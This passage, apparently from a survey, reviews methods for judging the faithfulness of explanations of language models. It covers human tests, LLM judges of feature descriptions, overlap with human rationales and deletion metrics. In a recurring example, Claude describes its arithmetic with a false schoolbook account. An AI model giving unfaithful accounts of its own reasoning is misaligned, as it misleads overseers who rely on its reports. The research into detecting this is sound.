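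An unfaithful explanation can pass even a well-run prediction test. Claude says that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This explanation is false, but it would let anyone predict Claude's answer to that sum and to every other sum Claude gets right. It could fail the test only on sums where Claude's actual method gives a different result from the schoolbook one. People can therefore predict what a model does on the inputs tested without knowing how the model does it.

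### Objections to human tests and the case for them

El Zini and Awad consider word intrusion and similar experiments a step towards rigorous evaluation, but say they still lack "commonality and objectivity". The lack of commonality is clear from the figures they collect. The lack of objectivity is clearest in ratings, since a participant's choice of intruder can be checked against the word the experimenter added, and a prediction can be checked against the model's output.

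Results depend on who the judges are, even when there is a right answer. One item in the paper that introduced DistRatio was "poisson", "parametric", "markov", "bayesian", "stochastic" and "jodel". Anyone who has studied statistics will pick "jodel", an aircraft maker, while other people may find all six words equally strange. Luo and colleagues note that a doctor can follow medical terms that a layperson cannot, and that explanations have no common standard of understandability. Judges also do not always agree with each other. All three chose the same word on only 48% of SPINE's items, the highest figure in that experiment. A study should therefore describe its judges, and its result may not hold for other judges.

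Cost is a weaker objection, at least to word intrusion. The NNSE experiment paid crowd workers one cent per answer, so three answers on each of 300 dimensions cost $9. It costs more to test an explanation where people would use it, for example by measuring whether doctors who see it save more patients. Madsen and colleagues say that NLP researchers rarely run such studies because they take time and each applies to a single use.

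The most serious objection to human evaluation is that false explanations can score well if they are persuasive. Developers who keep the explanation methods that people rate highly select for plausibility, whether or not the explanations are faithful. This danger is smaller in prediction tests, because a convincing but false explanation lowers the score if it leads people to make wrong predictions.

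One argument for human tests is that an explanation nobody can use has failed, even if it is perfectly faithful. Luo and colleagues hold that an explanation must be understandable to some degree to be useful. Madsen and colleagues note that people need explanations to name only one or two of very many causes, and they want researchers to test both faithfulness and usefulness to people. This argument justifies human tests, but passing them is only a necessary condition for interpretability. If an explanation doesn't help people find the intruder or predict the model's behaviour, it hasn't made the model interpretable to them, but even if it does help, its faithfulness still needs separate evidence.

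### Language models as judges

Human judges are too slow for some current research, such as work on sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will have a meaning people can recognise, as they hoped for the dimensions of sparse embeddings. There are far too many features for people to inspect, so one language model writes a description of each feature from passages that activate it, and another scores the description.

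*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three common ways to score a description of a feature, all of them prediction tests in which a model replaces the human participant. In simulation, the judging model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage contains anything that fits the description. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens fit.

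A judge can do well on such a test without using the description if something else gives the answers away. Chen looked for such giveaways in the fuzzing data of Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks only the strongly active tokens. In passages that do not, it marks random tokens, and it decides how many by counting all the active tokens in the first group, including weakly active ones. The inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and within one run they all have the same number. For one feature, every inactive passage had two marks and every active one had one, so counting the marks gave the right answer on all 25 passages.

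Chen applied this rule to 500 features of GPT-2. The rule answers "yes" unless a passage has the number of marks used for inactive passages, and it uses neither the description nor the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive passages, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same features. The rule had an unfair advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in inactive passages. A version that inferred this number from the unlabelled passages still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on the few stored runs for a newer model, Gemma.

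Simulation data have similar flaws. Neuronpedia cuts most of its passages so that the feature's strongest activity falls on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token, without any description of the feature, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

These results do not show that the language models were counting marks. Chen also rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the number and position of the marks gave no clue to the answer. The counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance, while one of the original judges, a Llama model, scored almost the same as before. That judge had evidently not been relying on the count. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or methods are wrong. However, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not, on its own, strong support for a description, because a rule that does not use the description can score higher.

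Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, and checking what happens when the judge gets the description of a different feature. On passages cut at random points, the judge, a small open Llama model, had an average correlation of 0.194 when given the real descriptions and 0.019 when given shuffled ones. The first figure is low, but the difference shows that the judge was using the descriptions. However, Chen cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues which found that a description can score highly in simulation and still miss the causal role of the model component it describes.

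Researchers also use models as stand-ins for people when they test explanations of individual outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to predict the outputs of another model with the same architecture, given inputs and explanations. The paper treats the gain in accuracy as an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But a model with the same architecture may benefit from an explanation that no person could follow. Madsen and colleagues warned in 2021 that replacing people with simulated users gives over-optimistic results.

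A capable judge can also make an explanation seem better than it is. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models that act as simulators can bypass the explanations. A model that can solve the task itself may predict another model's correct answers without help, so its predictions can be accurate even when the explanation is useless. As with human participants, the score is meaningful only when compared with the score for predictions made without the explanation.

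## Comparison with human annotations

In a user study, participants have to judge each new explanation. To avoid this, many researchers collect human annotations once and compare every explanation with that same set. These annotations are of two quite different kinds.

Two annotators might label "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" in different ways, neither having looked at a language model. One might highlight "keys" as the word that justifies the plural verb. This is a rationale annotation, because it gives a reason. The other might record that "keys" is a plural noun and the subject of "are", which is a linguistic annotation because it states a fact about the sentence without giving a reason.

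### Overlap scores in ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turns seven existing datasets into a shared benchmark for rationales. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Agreement on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say what effect a medical trial reported | 4,761 | not measured |
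| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Say whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Say whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Say whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Say whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

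The figures for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are probably too high, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own choices. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

ERASER has two main overlap scores for methods that select tokens. Token F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the method's tokens that the annotators also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the annotators' tokens that the method found. The other score is an F1 computed from matching spans. A method's span counts as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with a human span is above 0.5. IOU is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in at least one.

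Suppose a review reads "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful", and an annotator marks "the acting is truly wonderful" as the reason for calling it positive. An explanation method picks "truly wonderful". Two tokens are in both spans and five are in at least one, so the IOU is 0.4, which is too low to count as a match. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, so token F1 is about 0.57. If the method also picks "is", which adds no information about the film, token F1 rises to 0.75 and the IOU rises to 0.6, which counts as a full match.

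Other methods give every word a score. ERASER measures how well these scores rank the annotated words above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Matches and faithfulness

DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not show that the model relied on the words in those rationales. Annotators explain why a label is right, which may have little to do with why a model chose it.

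*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites as a warning a well-known classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An annotator would presumably justify the same labels with the religious content. A faithful explanation that named "Posting" and "Host" would then have no overlap with the annotation, while an explanation that named the religious words would get a perfect score and hide the classifier's reliance on headers.

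ERASER's results include a similar case. In one of its systems, one network selects words from the text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. We therefore know which words the prediction came from, though not why the first network selected them. On Movie Reviews, a version trained without human rationales scored 0.92 out of 1 on the task, but its IOU F1 was 0.012, which means the words it selected almost never matched the annotators' spans.

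The two standards also favour different attribution methods. On five of the seven datasets, attention weights matched the human annotations better than LIME's scores did. On all seven, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those with the most attention, though only slightly on the two datasets with the longest texts. On CoS-E, LIME matched the annotations less well than random scores did (an AUPRC of 0.544 against 0.594), even though it had found words that mattered to the model.

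### Who annotates, and with what instructions

Human annotations also depend on what researchers ask annotators to mark. The original annotators of Movie Reviews marked 7% to 9% of the tokens on average. DeYoung and colleagues asked new annotators to mark all the evidence, and these annotators marked 19%.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, studied such effects in controlled experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews. For each item, three workers saw the correct answer and marked the words that supported it.

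Chiang and Lee warned workers that annotations with no marked words would be rejected. Even so, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations were empty when they accepted workers with approval rates above 80%, compared with about 1.7% when they required 95%. Even some workers with high approval rates were careless, marking only the first word or random words, and some of these workers had the marketplace's "Master" qualification. For the remaining experiments, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand.

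They gave these workers seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague and asked for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two others added examples of either single words or longer phrases. The last was precise and told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. On SST-2, workers marked 21% of the words with the precise instructions and 45% after seeing the phrase examples. The precise instructions also led to the best agreement between workers, while the examples did not improve agreement. Most of these agreement patterns did not appear on CoS-E.

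The instructions also affected which explanation method did best on SST-2. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, agreed with the annotations from the precise test with a score of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the plain gradient. With the annotations based on phrase examples, Integrated Gradients scored 0.34 and the plain gradient 0.41. The model and its word scores were the same in both comparisons, but the annotations differed, and so did the number of top words that Chiang and Lee took from each method. On CoS-E, however, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad stayed far ahead of the other methods under all seven instructions.

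Chiang and Lee also tested occlusion, which hides each word in turn and measures the change in the model's output. The precise test asked workers to imagine nearly the same thing, yet occlusion agreed with them less (0.34) than the gradient methods did. One likely reason is that the words whose removal would change a person's mind often differ from those whose removal changes the model's output.

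According to Chiang and Lee, none of ERASER's seven datasets came with full details of both the annotators' qualifications and the instructions they received. Researchers who use ERASER therefore cannot tell how much either affected their results.

### Testing the human rationales themselves

If human rationales are a good standard for explanations of models, they should also do well on tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) checked this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. It measured sufficiency, which is high when the marked words alone lead the model to nearly the same prediction, and comprehensiveness, which is high when removing the marked words lowers the model's confidence. In the paper's version, both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

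Human rationales often scored poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler statistical models.

A human rationale can score low because the annotator omitted something relevant or because the model had not learned something. One text said that the album *No Way Out* came out in July 1997, and the claim to check was that it appeared in that year. The human rationale left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, an annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment, so removing the marked insult hardly changed the prediction. A third annotator correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that made two sentences contradict each other, but the model had not learned that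 these words conflict, and the sufficiency was 0.002.

A high score can also be misleading. Annotators mark nothing in a comment that contains no personal attack, and one of these empty rationales had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" when given no text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the model's behaviour on an empty input.

They also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it saw only the rationales, both with its original training and after training on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model that read full texts. Human rationales can therefore contain excellent evidence for the right answer but poorly describe how a model uses the text.

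The two ways of evaluating an explanation therefore conflict. A method that copied the annotators perfectly would get the best possible overlap scores but often mediocre faithfulness scores. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

### Reference explanations in free text

Some human annotations are written explanations instead of highlighted text. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues asked crowd workers to explain in their own words how two sentences were related. Researchers often compare a model's explanation with such annotations using BLEU, a machine translation metric based on the word sequences that two texts share.

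If the reference is "the verb is plural because keys is plural", a word-overlap metric would give a high score to the false explanation "the verb is plural because cabinet is plural", which differs by one word. It would give a score close to zero to "are agrees with its subject, keys", which is correct but shares only one word with the reference. Luo and colleagues point out that an explanation can also give a different reason from the reference and still be valid.

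Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each test item, which let them score people the same way they scored models. They compared the third human explanation with the first two, then checked samples of the explanations by hand.

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Correct when checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Model that chooses a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 35% |
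| Model that explains first, then chooses a label | 24.14 | 50% |
| The same, with attention | 27.58 | 64% |

BLEU ranked the three models correctly. But the worst model scored almost as high as people and the other two scored higher, although about a third of even the best model's explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human evaluation instead.

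The human explanations used as references can be bad. *WT5?!* (2020) quotes an example from CoS-E in which the question is what a girl thought boys had, the answer is "cooties", and the human explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". A model that gave a sensible explanation would score poorly against this reference.

Newer scores depend less on exact wording. BERTScore compares word vectors, and BLEURT is a network trained to imitate human ratings. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), on explanations of implicit hate speech, the rank correlation with people's ratings of informativeness was 0.34 for BERTScore and 0.5 for BLEURT. Both correlations are too weak for the scores to replace human ratings. On e-SNLI, the usual workaround is to check 50 to 100 explanations by hand, as *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes. Similarity scores are still used, however.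 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, reports both BLEU and BERTScore as signs of how plausible its explanations are.

Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would show only that a model explains a label as people do, not how the model reached that label. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 using the method taught in school would pass, even though Claude computed the sum differently.

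### Language models' own rationales

A current language model can mark words in a text as the reasons for its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares such rationales with human ones for four fairly small open models. Brandl and Eberle asked each model to classify a text. In the sentiment and forced labour tasks, they requested a rationale only if the answer was right.

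On English film-review sentences, the models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for classification, but their rationales mostly agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6). Mistral still scored 0.96 in Danish and 0.97 in Italian, but its agreement with human rationales fell to 0.32 and 0.31. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at a task and justify its answers with different words from those people choose.

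Low agreement may also mean that the task has no single human rationale. Brandl and Eberle personally recruited and instructed three people to annotate evidence about climate claims. The average kappa between the annotators was only 0.36, so no rationale could agree closely with all three.

Brandl and Eberle found that the models' own rationales did reasonably well on faithfulness tests, whereas attribution methods tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. Annotators would seldom mark such tokens, so methods that pick them will score poorly against human annotations. A poor score does not show that the attributions are wrong, because a model may well depend on formatting.

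Human references are a less suitable standard when models write better explanations than the annotators. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that readers sometimes prefer a model's explanation to a crowd worker's. Scoring the model's explanation by its similarity to the crowd worker's would penalize this improvement. But readers' preference does not show what produced the model's decision. The paper also cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly manipulated, so a human rationale may not faithfully describe even the annotator's own decision.

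Some recent reference annotations are only partly human. For two datasets without rationales, *LIME-LLM* (2026) had language models mark the important words, using prompts based on 30 human-annotated examples per dataset. Agreement with these annotations mostly shows that an explanation matches another model's prediction of which words people would mark.

### What a treebank label shows about a model

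Linguistic annotations avoid some of these difficulties because they are not meant as explanations. Many come from treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have annotated with parts of speech and parse trees. Researchers use the labels to train probes or to test whether a model's attention weights follow grammatical links. El Zini and Awad describe one study in which certain attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) in BERT each corresponded to a particular grammatical relation.

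Suppose that in thousands of sentences, one attention head connects verbs to the nouns that a treebank labels as their subjects. This shows that the head's weights track subjects in sentences like these, but not that the model uses the head to choose the verb, or that the head would still find a subject that is not the first noun.

A treebank gives "keys" the same label whether we test a trained network, a network with random weights or no network at all, so the label alone cannot explain why a particular model wrote "are". Any evidence about the model has to come from how the experimenter uses the label.

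A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Annotation schemes differ over whether the preposition or the noun is the head of the phrase "to the cabinet", so a model that fails to match one treebank may match another. A model may also produce the correct verb forms by a method that no grammar describes.

Linguistic labels can still help build an explanation. Solinsky and Pakhomov needed to know which nouns were plural before they could look for plural markers in Pythia-70m, but only their intervention showed that the model used the markers.

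### Whether better annotation would help

People who rate explanations directly are judging the explanations themselves, but they may disagree with each other. Comparing explanations with a fixed set of human annotations is repeatable, since two laboratories that score the same explanations in the same way get the same result. However, the annotators may have been answering a different question, such as why a label is right or what the grammar of the sentence is.

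Rationale annotations do not remove subjectivity either. They record one group's judgements, which researchers then have to decide how to combine. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares two options on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. One keeps every word that any annotator marked and the other keeps only the words that all of them marked, so the same annotations produce two different answer keys. Collecting more labels would not resolve this, because the spread of labels does not reveal individual annotators' reasons (*Agree, Disagree, Explain*, 2025).

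In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers to align their attention with human rationales. Some classifiers learned from majority votes, and others from graded scores that preserved disagreement among annotators. They report that the graded scores generally improved results.

Their detailed figures are more mixed. On the Portuguese data, a system trained on majority votes had both the best IOU F1 and the best AUPRC. On the English data, the system with the best IOU F1 was trained on rationales made of randomly sampled words. Another English system ranked ninth of ten on IOU F1 but fourth on AUPRC, so the ranking still depended on the score used. That system also had the highest comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness, despite its poor agreement with people. Small differences may be due to chance, since the experiments used a single random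 seed.

Better annotation can make an answer key less noisy and show where people differ, but the key still won't describe the model, because the annotators never examined it. QUACKIE, a question-answering benchmark, derives its key from the way the task is built instead of from annotators' rationales, but a model can still reach the right answer in a way the key doesn't capture. Even annotators who agreed on every word would not mark "Posting" as the reason to label a message as Christian or atheist, though a model might rely on it.

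## Removing or changing words and watching the prediction

Researchers can test faithfulness without human annotations by deleting or changing the words that an explanation marks as important, running the model again, and measuring how much the prediction changes. This works even when the model is wrong, because the test starts from the class the model predicted.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

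Let s(x) be the probability that a model gives to the class it predicted for an input x. We follow that same class when we run the model on altered versions of x. For a rationale R, DeYoung and colleagues defined the two scores that Carton and colleagues later applied to human rationales:

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Carton and colleagues rescaled the scores so that higher is always better, which means published figures are not all comparable. DeYoung and colleagues score an attribution method by taking its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn as the rationale and averaging the results.

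The two scores can favour opposite rationales. Suppose that a review consists of three words, "great, superb, fun", and that a model calls it positive with these invented probabilities:

| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great, superb, fun | 0.95 |
| great | 0.80 |
| fun | 0.60 |
| superb, fun | 0.93 |
| great, superb | 0.82 |

Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 for "great" and 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for "fun", so "great" is the better rationale by this measure. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 for "great" and 0.95 − 0.82 = 0.13 for "fun", so "fun" is better by this measure. The scores conflict because "great" and "superb" are redundant. Either word alone is strong evidence, but removing one barely changes the prediction while the other remains.

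Both results are correct. "Great" on its own comes closer to preserving the prediction, while removing "fun" from the whole review changes the prediction more. The conflict also depends on limiting the rationale to one word. The rationale "great, superb" has a sufficiency of 0.13 and a comprehensiveness of 0.35, which are both better than the scores for either single word.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how changes to the input affect the model's output. If the changes are deletions, the predicted drop in probability is the sum of the deleted words' scores.

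Suppose an attribution gives "great" 0.02, "superb" 0.02 and "fun" 0.13. It exactly predicts the effect of deleting "great" or "fun" alone. For deleting "great" and "superb" together, it predicts a drop of 0.04, but the actual drop is 0.35. Scores of 0.175 each for "great" and "superb" would match the joint deletion but overstate the effect of deleting "great" alone. Which attribution has the lower infidelity therefore depends on how often the experimenter deletes one word and how often two. This is one reason toolkits that change the input in different ways by default can give the same explanation such different infidelity scores.

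### Opposite verdicts on real explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found such a conflict in practice. They trained a small network on film reviews and used four attribution methods to explain its prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was the worst of the four by sufficiency, but the best when they measured what fraction of the words they had to delete, starting with the most important, before the predicted class changed. Word omission, which scores each word by the drop in probability when that word alone is missing, was the best by sufficiency and the worst by the fraction of words deleted.

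Finding out which metric to trust requires pairs of explanations in which one is already known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a paradox, since nobody can be sure which explanation is more faithful while the measurement of faithfulness is in dispute. They therefore paired the scores from a real attribution method with random scores, which have no connection to the model. A metric's diagnosticity is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the real attribution as more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

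| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does the probability rise as words return, least important first? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words to delete before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
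| Does the class change without the top word? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric does so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most of its comparisons are ties. The metric above it has a weakness when the model predicts "positive" even for an empty text, because deleting words from a positive review may then never change the class, however good the explanation is.

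Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have high diagnosticity and require little computation. But comprehensiveness still failed to rate the real attribution above random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers use these metrics to compare methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, which is much harder than telling LIME from random numbers. The test also assumes that the real attributions are the more faithful ones. Lyu and colleagues object that if we knew in advance which explanations were more faithful, we would not need faithfulness metrics. Chan and colleagues presumed that word omission was faithful, but it is so similar to comprehensiveness that the two should agree even if both are wrong.

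Diagnosticity also varies considerably between experiments. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of only 39% for normalised comprehensiveness and 35% for normalised sufficiency. The paper's "soft" versions, which account for each word's importance instead of simply keeping or deleting the word, reached 53% and 46%. These improved metrics still ranked attribution methods differently from each other.

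### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists often assess tests whose true answers they cannot observe. They hold that a valid test must give consistent results, although a consistent test may still be invalid. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to faithfulness metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used four attribution methods that score pixels to explain a classifier of small photographs. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which finds outlines in the picture without using the classifier.

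Their main metric was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the classifier's confidence as more and more pixels are replaced in order of relevance. They treated each of 10,000 images as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it was that high partly because the metric consistently ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37.

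The order of replacement mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most relevant pixels first, SHAP or gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value) did best, depending on whether they filled the gaps with random colours or with the average colour. When they replaced the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed. Gradient × input came last, and the edge detector was among the top two methods, although its output contained no information about the classifier. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, so those areas were replaced first, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information that the classifier uses.

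Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one kind of data, and they present their results only as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable. Some of the disagreement between images may also reflect real differences between the methods, since one may describe the classifier better on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of trucks. It is harder to explain the edge detector's success this way, because an edge detector ignores the model. Its success is a good reason to include a baseline that ignores the model in any deletion test. For text, the baseline could score words by length or position.

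### Inputs unlike the training data

If we delete "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet", the model receives "The to the cabinet", which probably resembles almost nothing in its training data. If the probability of "are" then falls, the cause may be the missing plural noun or the model's erratic behavior on broken sentences. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, and Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal devoted a 2021 paper to it. According to Lyu and colleagues, the problem is more serious for text than for images, because removing one pixel hardly changes a picture while removing one word can make a sentence meaningless.

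A remedy from research on images is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The experimenter removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, in both the training and test data, then trains a new model on the modified data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, a drop in accuracy should come from the missing information. Lyu and colleagues report that image classifiers retrained this way still had decent accuracy with 90% of their input features removed. Some of the large drops in earlier deletion tests may therefore have occurred because the inputs were unlike the training data.

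ROAR takes a lot of computation, since it trains a model from scratch for every method and every amount of deletion. It also cannot score an individual explanation, only a method as a whole. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study for both reasons. Lyu and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that the retrained model is no longer the model we wanted to explain. If we removed "great" from every review in the training data, the new model could learn to rely on "superb" and be just as accurate. This would show that the data contain a substitute for "great", but not that the original model ignored the word.

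Other researchers keep the same model and make smaller changes to the input. In 2022 Yin and colleagues kept every word but slightly altered its vector in the direction that most affects the model. The prediction should be more sensitive to such changes in important words. Lyu and colleagues criticise this method too, because some word vectors have many close neighbours and others have few. A change of the same size may therefore leave one vector resembling an ordinary word's but turn another into something the model has never encountered.

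Deletion tests would favour some explanations over others even if their inputs were perfectly natural. They measure a word's importance by what happens when it is missing, which is itself a method of explanation. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof by Ju and colleagues that, under certain restrictions, AOPC reduces to scoring each feature by the effect of leaving it out. Methods that work by deleting words therefore have an advantage. This may partly explain why LIME, which identifies important words by removing words, did better than attention on comprehensiveness in ERASER.

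A developer can also optimise explanations for these metrics directly. In 2023 Zhou and Shah used a search algorithm to find the explanations with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. These explanations also did decently on several other metrics, so Lyu and colleagues do not think the ability to optimise for the two scores discredits them. But they leave deletion tests off their list of recommended evaluations, whereas Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

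### Tests for free-text explanations

An explanation in prose does not specify which words to delete, so a common alternative is to alter the input and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. In 2021 Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith proposed adding noise to the input and comparing the effects on the predicted label and on the explanation. If the explanation describes what produced the label, both should remain stable up to the same amount of noise. Their other test checks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. It relies on an attribution method to identify those words, so its results are no more reliable than that method.

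We can also change words more deliberately. If we replace "keys" with "key" and the model switches to "is", its explanation should no longer mention a plural subject. If we insert a word and the answer changes, but the new explanation leaves that word out, the explanation is probably incomplete, though the word may have affected the answer indirectly by changing how the model processed the other words.

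An explanation can fit the model's prediction after every such change to the input and still be unfaithful. Claude's schoolbook account of how it adds 36 and 59 would fit 46 + 59 equally well, but that would not make the account more faithful. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat these tests as necessary conditions, which can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful.

Other metrics edit the explanation instead of the input. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two of them on explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers. On ECQA, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, one metric classed the explanation as faithful and the other did not in 48.3% of cases on average. Across all six datasets, the figure was 50.4%.

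What these figures mean depends on what the metrics do. One of them, from the LExT framework, is the average of three scores:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, then says whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question with the rewritten version in front of it. The explanation scores 1 if the answer changes.
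- The model names the five most important words, and the experimenter removes them. The explanation scores well if the model then replies that it has too little information.

The other metric resembles the middle item. The model makes as few edits as possible to make the explanation support a particular wrong answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the model then gives that answer.

Both metrics mostly show whether a model follows text in its prompt. A model that always did so would pass the editing tests, however it had reached its original answer. Being able to answer questions from an explanation shows that the explanation is informative, which is a separate property. When a model had answered a question wrongly, Dhaini and colleagues had it write a new explanation for the correct answer, so some explanations in the study were for answers the model had not given.

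Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold. The LExT score is continuous, so Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if it reached the 75th percentile for its model and dataset. The other metric has no such quota. Even if both metrics ranked all explanations identically, they would disagree whenever one passed more explanations than the other. Without ties, the LExT threshold would pass about a quarter of explanations. On ECQA, however, 131 of the 310 explanations by one Llama model passed LExT and failed the other metric. This means at least 42% passed LExT, so many of them must have been tied at the threshold.

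But if the metrics differed only in their thresholds, they would disagree in only one direction. On ECQA, an average of 104 explanations passed only LExT and 46 passed only the other metric, so the two metrics order explanations differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the averages were 119 and 10, so the difference in thresholds may account for most of the disagreement.

The choice of metric affected how well explanations worked as prompt examples. For each metric, Dhaini and colleagues put the six highest-scoring explanations into a prompt and measured the model's accuracy on other questions. For Mistral on GSM8K, examples chosen using LExT lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with random examples, and examples chosen using the other metric lowered it by 41 points.

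*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues used to test attribution metrics, to metrics for free-text explanations. Suppose a model correctly denies that Rihanna is a researcher, because she is a singer. An explanation that cites her profession is faithful, unlike one that cites her album sales. The paper edits models to have better grounds for saying which explanation is faithful, whereas Chan and colleagues relied on random scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a framework for checking metrics of chain-of-thought explanations, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

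### Three choices in every metric

So far the conflicts between metrics might look like a list of separate defects. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most of them have a common source. They rewrote eight metrics for attributions and rationales in a single form, in which each metric consists of three choices. Comparisons are the altered inputs on which the experimenter runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good result on each of them. Aggregation is the way of combining the results into one score. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

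Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

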